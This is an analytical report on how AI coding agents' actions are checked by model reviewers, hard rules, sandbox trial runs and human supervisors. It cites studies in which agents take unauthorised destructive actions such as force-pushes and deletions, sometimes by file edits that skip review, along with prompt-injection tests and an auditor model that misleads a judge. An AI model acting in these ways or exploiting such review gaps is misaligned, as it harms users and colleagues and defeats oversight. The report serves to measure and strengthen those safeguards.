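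The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4% because it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% to 17% is a difference of only five or six actions.

### Seeing the danger and misreading the consent

When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the reviewer had usually noticed that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a program), and the agent force-pushes, replacing the version on the server along with its history. The request relates to the action but doesn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer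 treated that as permission for the new one.

The same mistake could happen in the shop. Suppose the manager writes "sort out the summer promotions" and the optimiser cancels a discount that a supplier has already paid for. A reviewer might correctly classify the cancellation as risky, then allow it because the manager asked for changes to promotions.

People who click through prompts fail differently, because they stop reading them. The model reviewer applies the same check to the hundredth command as to the first, and in Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers it blocked 89% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, and probably nothing in the testers' tasks resembled permission for them. Permission is harder for the reviewer to judge when the user has made a vague but related request.

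Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every wording it had tried by March outweighed the benefits. The instructions in the November documentation require the user's message to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" does not authorise a force-push unless the message also names the branch. One approval normally covers one action. Anthropic gives no new miss rate for these instructions, so it is unclear how much they help.

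The reviewer also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at every check to find them. When a long session fills the model's memory, the software shortens the earlier part, and the sentence that set the limit can disappear. Anthropic recommends a hard rule for any limit that must always hold.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who has been running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every command carefully. If a careful reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, switching to auto mode would raise the miss rate from 10% to 17%.

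### A reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines a model reviewer with a sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but must request permission to act outside it, for example to contact a website. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a reviewer that answers these requests in place of the user.

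One illustration of the reviewer's effect covers 10,000 actions from the company's own use. The agent carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

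These numbers measure the workload but can't give an error rate, because nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the seven denials were correct. Trębacz and colleagues measured the catch rate separately, on OpenAI's synthetic cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, and missed 9.7%. Auto mode missed 17%, but Anthropic tested it on real cases, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

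OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is the false-block rate only if the users were right. Since people approve most prompts and often miss dangerous ones, some of those denials may have been correct.

The reviewer in Codex is given more information than the one in Claude Code. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the agent's visible progress updates and the results of tools, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing them. It could therefore check who owns job abc123 before allowing the agent to cancel it. This access also lets text from an attacker reach the reviewer. OpenAI's testers found cases where they could mislead it into approving a command.

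Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist attacks that hide instructions in material the agent will read. The firm ran 72 attacks ten times each. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of the attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer on, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With no reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% against the Claude models, so nearly all of the difference between the companies came from the agents. OpenAI's reviewer reduced successful attacks by about two thirds, but Claude's reviewer had almost nothing to catch, so the test does not settle which design resists attackers better. The comparison is also limited because the firm developed the attacks against an older Claude model and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

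Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. This limit, like the reviewer, applies only to requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer wouldn't see it, or could make a harmful request look innocent. They don't present the reviewer as protection against such a model.

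### 128 ambiguous requests

Both companies were testing their own products. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) was the first independent test of auto mode, and it concentrated on vague requests, the reviewer's known weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for routine maintenance: cancelling jobs on a shared computer, deleting stored files, deleting branches and restarting faulty services. The requests vary in how directly they are worded, how many targets they could cover and how sensitive the system is. For example, the wording ranges from a direct instruction to cancel a job to a remark that a stale job "could use attention".

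An answer key lists what each request authorises the agent to do. In one group of requests, the user asks the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers. According to the key, the agent may cancel only the user's own jobs, but a colleague's job with a matching ticket number is next to them.

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues gave each request once to Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in an isolated test environment. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these were unauthorised. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or 19.8%.

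| Task | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 (93%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Some of these misses happened because the reviewer never saw the action. The test environment kept its lists of jobs, files and services in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often opened the list and removed the entry directly. Auto mode treats this as an ordinary edit to a project file and doesn't review it. The agent made 93 such edits, and the 51 that were unauthorised all went through. The agent used whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying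 to evade the reviewer.

On the actions that the reviewer did see, it missed 64 of 91, or 70.3%. If *s* is the share of unauthorised actions that reach the reviewer and *m*ᵣ is its miss rate on those, the overall miss rate is

*M* = (1 − *s*) + *s* · *m*ᵣ

Here *s* is 64%, so *M* is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703, or 81%. The unreviewed edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. If the reviewer had checked them and missed the same proportion as before, it would have caught only about 15 of them, lowering the overall miss rate by about 11 percentage points to 70%. Most of the problem was therefore the reviewer's judgement.

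The reviewer blocked authorised actions about as often as unauthorised ones. It stopped 22 of the 69 authorised actions it saw (32%) and 27 of the 91 unauthorised ones (30%), so overall its verdicts were about as informative as the coin-tosser's in the off-switch example. Agents sometimes retried blocked restarts one at a time, which inflated the number of false blocks. The reviewer also did better on some tasks; when the agent was cancelling jobs, for example, auto mode stopped 47% of the unauthorised actions and 11% of the authorised ones. At a false-block rate of 32%, an agent would reach twenty denials after about 63 harmless actions, so a person would soon be approving actions again.

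The reviewer seems to have reacted more to how risky an action looked than to whether the user had authorised it. In the more sensitive systems, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The reviewer also missed a larger share of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target (94.4%) than when it covered many (77.6%), though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Deleting a single branch, for example, looks routine unless the reviewer knows that it belongs to a colleague. Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm risky actions instead of denying them.

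Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. All of the gain came from restarting services, where safe completions rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Safe completions did not change for cancelling jobs or deleting branches, and they fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for deleting stored files.

The test was limited to one agent model, artificial tasks and one run per request. It also relied on another AI model, Claude Opus, to label the actions using the answer key. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

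A more serious objection is that the reviewer may have had no way of knowing the right answer. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same requests on newer versions of three products. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. A human reviewer with only that information might have approved many of them too. In such a case a colleague still loses a job or a file, but the remedy may be a clearer request instead of a better reviewer.

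The exemption for file edits remained in place after the test. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a later comparison of approval systems, describes the same exemption in the version it tested. The documentation from late November still exempts edits in the working folder, except in a list of protected locations. This is reasonable for program code, which does nothing until someone runs or publishes it. But if the shop kept its live price list as a file in the working folder, an agent could change every price without review.

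### How 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate describes a reviewer working on a particular collection of cases, so it changes when the collection does. Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%:

| Harmful or unauthorised actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in the tester study | 11% |
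| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the reviewer saw | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, all actions | 81.0% |

Anthropic changed the reviewer between some of these tests, so differences in the cases don't explain all of the variation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on one set of improvements, which lowered the miss rate on its attacks from 12% to 7%. Even so, the two largest figures date from within weeks of the 17% figure, and Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in workload.

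Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The collection therefore leaves out any unauthorised deletion or other overeager action that nobody noticed, and these are probably harder for a model to notice too. If so, 17% underestimates the miss rate for all overeager actions, though nobody knows by how much.

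AmPermBench has the opposite bias. Ji and colleagues chose requests with unclear scope and placed forbidden targets right next to permitted ones. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer such cases, so the rate there is probably below 81%.

The effect of the mix is easy to calculate. If a share *w* of harmful actions is ambiguous and the rest are clear, then

*m* = *w* · *m*(ambiguous) + (1 − *w*) · *m*(clear)

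Suppose a reviewer misses 81% of ambiguous harmful actions and 5% of clear ones. The same reviewer would miss 17% of all harmful actions in an organisation where 16% of them are ambiguous, and 43% in one where half are.

Similar shifts appear within single tests. Without the file-deletion tasks, the miss rate on AmPermBench would be 64% instead of 81%. OpenAI's reviewer caught 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks when Trębacz and colleagues counted three kinds of attack, and 90.2% when they also counted others, such as deleting or tampering with data. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. That may be right, but the catch rate then also depends on which actions a tester considers harmful.

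A company that wants to know its reviewer's miss rate therefore has to test the reviewer on the kinds of action its own system takes. The shop could write fifty requests in its manager's usual style, including hurried ones, and record which price changes she would have accepted for each. It should report the results separately for each kind of action, because the average miss rate will change with the mix of work.

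### Manual approval and auto mode in real sessions

Tests on selected cases also don't measure how often agents attempt harmful actions. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to showing whether users are better off with a model reviewer. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

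An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from a reversible change on the user's own computer (0), through damage to a live system (7), to permanent harm to the whole company (10). The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to distinguish an agent that deletes a database unasked from one that deletes it because the user told it to. The two percentages include only harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity.

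Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, the percentages depend on what triggers a flag. Suppose each mode produced 63 sessions with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the rate would be 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions in either group or explain how flagging works, so we can't rule this out. The bias could also hide part of auto mode's benefit.

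Users chose their own modes, which could also bias the result in either direction. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake there could do serious damage, and their sessions would then contain more serious harm whichever mode they used. But people may have used auto mode for longer tasks, where the agent takes more actions and so has more chances to do harm in each session.

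The grader may also have made the reviewer's typical mistake of treating a vague request as consent, since it had to make much the same judgment when it decided how explicitly the user had asked. If so, it would have recorded some of the reviewer's misses as actions the user wanted, and the 2.4% would be too low. Anthropic doesn't mention any human check of the grades.

Counting denials doesn't resolve the question either. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

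A randomised comparison would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could assign new users to one of the two modes at random, draw a random sample of all their sessions, and have people who don't know which mode was used count the serious harms per thousand actions.

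## Rules and model reviewers compared and combined

An organisation writes a hard rule before any case comes up, while a model reviewer decides each case when it arrives. Legislators face the same choice. They can set a speed limit of 50 km/h, which lawyers call a rule, or require drivers to go at a reasonable speed, which lawyers call a standard. Kaplow (1992) observes in *Rules versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often, and a standard is better when cases are rare or very varied.

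### The best case for each

Model reviewers have made standards much cheaper to apply. In the tests behind *Shall We Approve?*, published in October 2026, a general-purpose model took about 3.3 seconds to review a command and cost about a tenth of a US cent. A checker built mainly on rules answered within a hundredth of a second and cost almost nothing. If an engineer on $60 an hour needs two hours to write and test a rule, the rule must replace about 104,000 model reviews before it saves any money. The company that makes 10,000 payments a quarter would need more than two and a half years to reach that number. Saving on fees is a weak reason to prefer rules, though the delay from model reviews can matter to an agent that takes hundreds of actions in a session.

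Writing rules may also become less work. *NOMOS* (2026) notes that hand-written checks only move the bottleneck from the model to the person who writes them, and describes software that turns a written policy into fixed checks automatically.

Predictability is a much better argument for rules. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. In a separate study, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Chenglin Yang requested one version of a model for 112 batches of reviews and received a different version for 50 of them. In 36 of those 50 batches, only one field in the log showed the switch, so a company could unknowingly run a different reviewer from the one it tested.

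Rules are also easier to audit, because anyone can read them and rerun them on last year's actions with the same result. But *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that rules that always give the same answer may still be incorrect or incomplete.

A fixed limit also has the advantage that an automated optimiser cannot get past it by persuasion or deception. *PROBE* (2026) describes an auditing model that learned to provoke AI agents into breaking policies. During training, the number of cases in which a model judge reported agents changing data without the user's confirmation rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check for the same violation confirmed none of them. The auditor had apparently learned to produce conversations that misled the judge. An optimiser that learns from a model reviewer's verdicts could likewise discover which harmful actions the reviewer accepts. A related problem occurs in regulation.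 *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that large firms can behave strategically to influence a standard that the regulator will set later, but cannot influence rules set in advance this way.

The best argument for model reviewers is that they can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down. Chenglin Yang tested 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections that the rules' developers had used to improve them. They missed 46 of 87 (52.9%) in a third collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. An extra pack of cloud rules caught 17 of the 46, but four model reviewers had caught all 17 without an update.

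Reviewers can also consider permission that is stated only in ordinary language. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave eight reviewers pairs of cases in which only the evidence of permission changed and the action stayed the same. For example, an assistant may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager withdraws it. Two reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Another, designed to detect unsafe content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, so a general safety filter is a poor substitute for a reviewer that checks permission.

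A rule can tell these cases apart if it looks up the delegation in a database, but not if it only matches the word "refund". Jing and colleagues also tested models on 1,215 requests whose permissions were already written in a formal language. The software that runs such policies answers every request correctly by definition, while the best model got 99.1% right. A rule should check permissions that exist as reliable data, leaving the model reviewer those found only in messages and documents.

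### Watching a command run

Rules and model reviewers usually check the text of a command, which may reveal very little about its effects. For example, a command to clear old build files runs whatever instructions the project contains. These might delete temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

*Shall We Approve?* tests CAPER, a method that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. The software takes a snapshot of a sandbox with no network access, runs the command there and records what happens. It condenses the record into a report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data such as passwords. A model reviewer compares this report with the user's request. The software keeps the result if the reviewer approves the command, but if the reviewer blocks it, the software restores the snapshot and sends the agent the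 reason.

The researchers used 682 programming tasks in which a legitimate request could lead to a particular harm, such as deleting data or leaking a password. In some tasks a file contained an attacker's instructions, in others the agent could easily make a mistake, and in the rest the request itself was dangerous given the state of the project.

| Check | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
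|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| CARE, built mainly on rules | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% |

CARE and auto mode each prevented about a quarter of the harm, and CAPER about two thirds. CARE and auto mode differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is far too small to favour either, since each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The comparison doesn't fully separate rules from models, because CARE sends the cases its rules can't settle to a model, and auto mode has rules of its own. The researchers also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer.

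In a closer comparison, Claude Code, the agent and the reviewing model stayed the same, and only the check changed, from auto mode's to CAPER's. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. All the percentages cover only tasks that received a final verdict under every system, and each system attempted each task once.

### Identical commands, different code

A second test in the same study shows why watching helps. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each one a safe twin with the same request, command and files, apart from the code of the tool that the command runs. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a tool. Both versions of the tool deploy the project, but the dangerous one also overwrites a source file.

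Someone who reads only the request and the command sees exactly the same text in both cases. On average, such a reader must block the dangerous commands and their safe twins equally often, so the catch rate *d* equals the false-block rate *f*. Substituting *f* = *d* into the formula for the value of a review gives

*p*·*d*·*L* − (1 − *p*)·*d*·*B* = *d* · [*pL* − (1 − *p*)*B*]

The best choice is to block every such command if the part in square brackets is positive and to allow them all if it is negative. Reading the text more carefully can't improve on either policy.

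As this predicts, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. When the researchers withheld the report of effects, CAPER's reviewer had the same weakness and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the safe twins and blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with 62.7% in auto mode and 69.6% with CARE.

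Having a model read the tool's code and predict its effects solved only part of the problem. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with observation, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Predictions seem to leave the reviewer too unsure to approve harmless tools, and they are especially weak for compiled programs, whose code the model could not read.

The shop could use the same method for a command such as "apply tonight's price file". Running it first on a copy of the price database would reveal whether the file also changes 300 other prices or the delivery fee. But the copy can't show how customers will respond, and a trial run is useless for a payment that leaves the company's control as soon as it is made. A hostile program might detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside it, and the study did not test attackers who adapt to CAPER. The trial run adds only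 about half a second to each approved command.

### Stating what the system may do

A reviewer needs to know both what an action does and whether anyone permitted it. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reported how the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code handled 128 vague maintenance requests. Auto mode had missed 81% of unauthorised actions on the same requests in April. The three reviewers approved 54% to 93% of the out-of-scope actions their agents attempted, and none blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

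Using a stronger model did not solve the problem of missed out-of-scope actions. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 such actions on a repeat test, and a stronger OpenAI model missed 82. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with a stronger model because it refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage of review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

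Giving the reviewer more facts didn't help either, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had stated. Across ten model settings, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 62% when the reviewer also received the results of earlier commands. To flag the deletion of a colleague's file, for example, a reviewer needs the rule that colleagues' files are off limits as well as the fact that the file belongs to a colleague.

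Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request. One statement, for example, permitted deleting only stored files that were in the development environment, belonged to a user called Alex and were part of a component called "auth". They put the same recorded actions to the reviewers again without carrying them out:

| Reviewer | Miss rate: original request | Miss rate: scope stated | False-block rate: original request | False-block rate: scope stated |
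|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These miss rates cover all 143 out-of-scope actions, including the 11 that did not depend solely on unstated rules. Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a reviewer stricter or more lenient.

Extra facts became useful once the scope was clear. Across the ten model settings, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of earlier commands cut it to 2%. The earlier results helped most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because the number doesn't reveal the owner. For those actions, adding them cut the miss rate from 60% with the scope alone to 4%.

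The agents also behaved better when the scope was stated. All three repeated the 128 tasks, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in the 384 runs.

These gains are a best case, because the researchers took the added statements from the answer key, so each statement contained exactly the conditions that determined which actions counted as out of scope. A real manager would forget some of these conditions. If she stated the ones that matter for half of the forbidden actions, and the reviewer missed 20% of those actions and 80% of the rest, it would still miss 50% overall.

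*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) offers somewhat less circular evidence. Beno tested models that score an action against written rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. A one-sentence rule doesn't settle whether moving a file to the trash is a violation, so he had AI models write examples and counterexamples for each rule without seeing the test actions. With these examples, one model, Jev 1.14, raised its catch rate from 89.3% to 98.2% and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. On scenarios written later, its catch rate rose from 84.6% to 95.6%. But the models that wrote the examples had read the rulebook used to label the actions, the actions were synthetic, and Beno works for a company developing such a product.

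A model reviewer may rate an action as poorly authorised and still approve it. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the possible damage to be small or reversible. Beno's design avoids this by having the model supply only scores, which fixed code turns into a decision. The code could require a block or a question whenever the authorisation score is low, however minor the damage looks.

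### When two checks make the same mistakes

Organisations often add a second check in the hope that it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose one check misses 30% of harmful actions and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, the second check misses 20% of the 30% that reach it, so together they miss

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

or 6%. If every action that the second check misses is also one that the first check misses, together they miss 20%, and the first check adds nothing. Overlap between these extremes gives

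*M* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *φ*·√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

where *φ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses. It is zero when the errors are independent. In this example *M* is about 0.06 + 0.18*φ*, and it reaches 20% when *φ* is about 0.76.

Chenglin Yang measured this overlap on 560 harmful actions. A set of rules missed 13.4% and a model reviewer missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two model reviewers that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between two model reviewers and 0.01 between the rules and a model reviewer. In the example above, those correlations would give joint miss rates of about 14% for two model reviewers and 6% for the rules and a model reviewer.

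Yang found similar overlap between models from different developers, so taking the second reviewer from another company did little to help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much independent information as two would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent.

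The result for rules and a reviewer is encouraging, but it does not prove that their errors are independent. The sample was too small, no attacker was trying to defeat both checks, and the developers had already used some of the same actions to improve the rules. On another team's collection of risky scripts, the overlap in errors was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Independence also has limited value if a check is weak, since rules that miss 53% of harmful actions in an unfamiliar area would still let through about half of what the reviewer misses.

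A check's own miss rate doesn't show how much it adds to other checks. Adding the pack of cloud rules to Yang's rule set reduced misses by 20%, but the pack caught nothing that a group of three model reviewers had missed. The shop should choose checks that work in different ways and then measure the miss rate of the whole combination.

False blocks should be measured as well, because they accumulate when every check has to approve. Jing and colleagues combined a very accurate reviewer with a second one. The second reviewer caught the only one of 448 forbidden requests that the first had approved, but it also refused 171 lawful requests that the first had approved. With that mix of requests, adding the second reviewer is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than 171 times as much harm as a false block. If just 1% of requests were forbidden, the ratio would have to exceed about 9,900.

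### Building a layered check

A practical design uses each kind of check for the actions it handles best. The shop's software would first test every proposal against a few absolute prohibitions, such as selling below cost or changing a customer's account. These have to come before any permissions, because otherwise a rule that allows price changes of up to 3% could approve a 2% cut that takes the price below cost. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require a person's approval and then rules that allow it, and the model can't change the outcome.

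The second layer allows routine actions under narrow permissions. The shop might allow changes of up to 3% to existing prices, with a cap on the cumulative change. OpenAI applies a similar policy to its coding agent's internet access. The agent may contact expected addresses, can't contact prohibited ones and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

Harmful actions that match a permission skip all the later checks. If prohibitions stop a share *b* of harmful actions, permissions let through a share *a*, and the later layers miss a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is

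*M* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)·*m*

With *b* = 30%, *a* = 5% and *m* = 20%, the design misses 18%. If staff keep adding exceptions until *a* reaches 20%, it misses 30%. Halving *m* would then only lower this to 25%, so a better reviewer can't make up for careless permissions. Claude Code has a setting that suspends every permission for shell commands while auto mode is on and sends nearly all of those commands to the reviewer, which adds some delay.

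Actions that match neither a prohibition nor a permission need a written scope, which is the third layer. The manager might write that the optimiser can change promotions for kitchen appliances, except those a supplier has paid for. Anthropic advises companies to write such entries as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. It also prevents Claude Code's reviewer from loading its special settings from files in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own permissions. The shop should likewise store the scope where the optimiser can't edit it.

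In the fourth layer, the software tries the action on a copy of the shop's data, and a model reviewer compares the observed effects with the written scope. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two model reviewers, each combined with explicit scope rules. Neither allowed any of the violations that the researchers could check for. The agent completed 89% of its normal tasks with the slower reviewer, which took 4.80 seconds per task, and 80% with the faster one, which took 1.33 seconds.

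The software should separately record cases where the reviewer gives no usable verdict. In one of Jing and colleagues' tests, formatting errors made a model's answers unusable in at least 117 of 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so a count of blocked actions would have made the reviewer look very effective. Requiring a fixed output format removed the failures.

A person decides the remaining cases, which are actions that the scope doesn't settle, actions that nobody can safely try first, and cases without a verdict. If the earlier layers work well, she gets few enough requests to read each one properly. The most useful question to ask her is often about the scope, for example whether the optimiser may ever end a promotion that a supplier has paid for. Her answer can go into the written scope and help with later cases. If the same question keeps coming up and the price database has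 the facts needed to answer it, the shop can turn her answer into a hard rule.

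## Execution without prior approval: supervising, auditing and undoing

In supervised execution, the pricing manager has to notice a wrong price after it takes effect, stop the optimiser and repair the damage. She may also have to set prices herself until the optimiser works again. She needs alerts, a stop control, good records and enough knowledge of the business to recognise a bad price. That knowledge may fade once she no longer sets prices.

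### What automation does to its supervisor

A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more of a given step or also took over a later step. For each outcome, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

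| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work and often made it feel lighter, but people coped worse when the automation stopped. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The findings on workload and awareness are the least certain. Six experiments found that more automation lowered workload, four found no effect and two found that it raised workload, and the average trend falls just short of statistical significance. Five experiments found that more automation reduced awareness, four found no effect and two found that it increased awareness. The taus measure how consistent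 a trend is, not how large it is, so a manager can't use them to predict how many extra mistakes she would make.

The losses were concentrated where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over badly would have serious consequences.

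The shop's manager crosses this boundary when her screen shows a price of £139 and not just a demand forecast. Recommendation, approval and supervised execution are therefore all past it, and a shop that stays in approval mode to keep its manager sharp may already have lost much of the benefit. But judging by the individual results, the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because nobody had to take over in most of the six. One of the two is Manzey and colleagues' experiment with a simulated life-support system.

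Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that these results don't carry over to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and the results of those four differed. More automation went with better routine performance among airline pilots and worse among military staff flying simulated drones, and it made no difference in the other two experiments. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, automation had no effect on the operators' routine performance or workload, and their awareness improved.

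Jamieson and Skraaning also report that engineers have found levels of automation unhelpful. Several airlines wrote policies around a fixed hierarchy of levels and later dropped it, because pilots switch the features of an autopilot on and off in many combinations. David Kaber, whom they were answering, had accepted that the experimental results were inconsistent but defended the models as handy and the best available. They reply that the lack of an alternative is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly.

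The objection is strong on routine performance but weak on breakdowns. Only one of the five experiments in their comparison, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to take over, and it found no effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020, in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the nuclear experiment was a poor test. They criticised its kind of automation and its measure of awareness, and thought it might have been too small to detect an effect.

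There is decent evidence that novices in laboratories take over badly from highly automated systems, but very little evidence either way about experts. A company can test how well its own staff take over by running a drill. The shop could switch off the optimiser one morning a month, have the manager price fifty products by hand, and compare her prices with those she set before the shop installed it.

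### Losing the skill to take over

In an experiment, the automation breaks down after hours of use at most, while a real supervisor may have relied on a system for months. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill over such a period. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. Once the software was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had its help.

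The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall is six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Inexperience can't explain the fall, because all 19 doctors were experienced.

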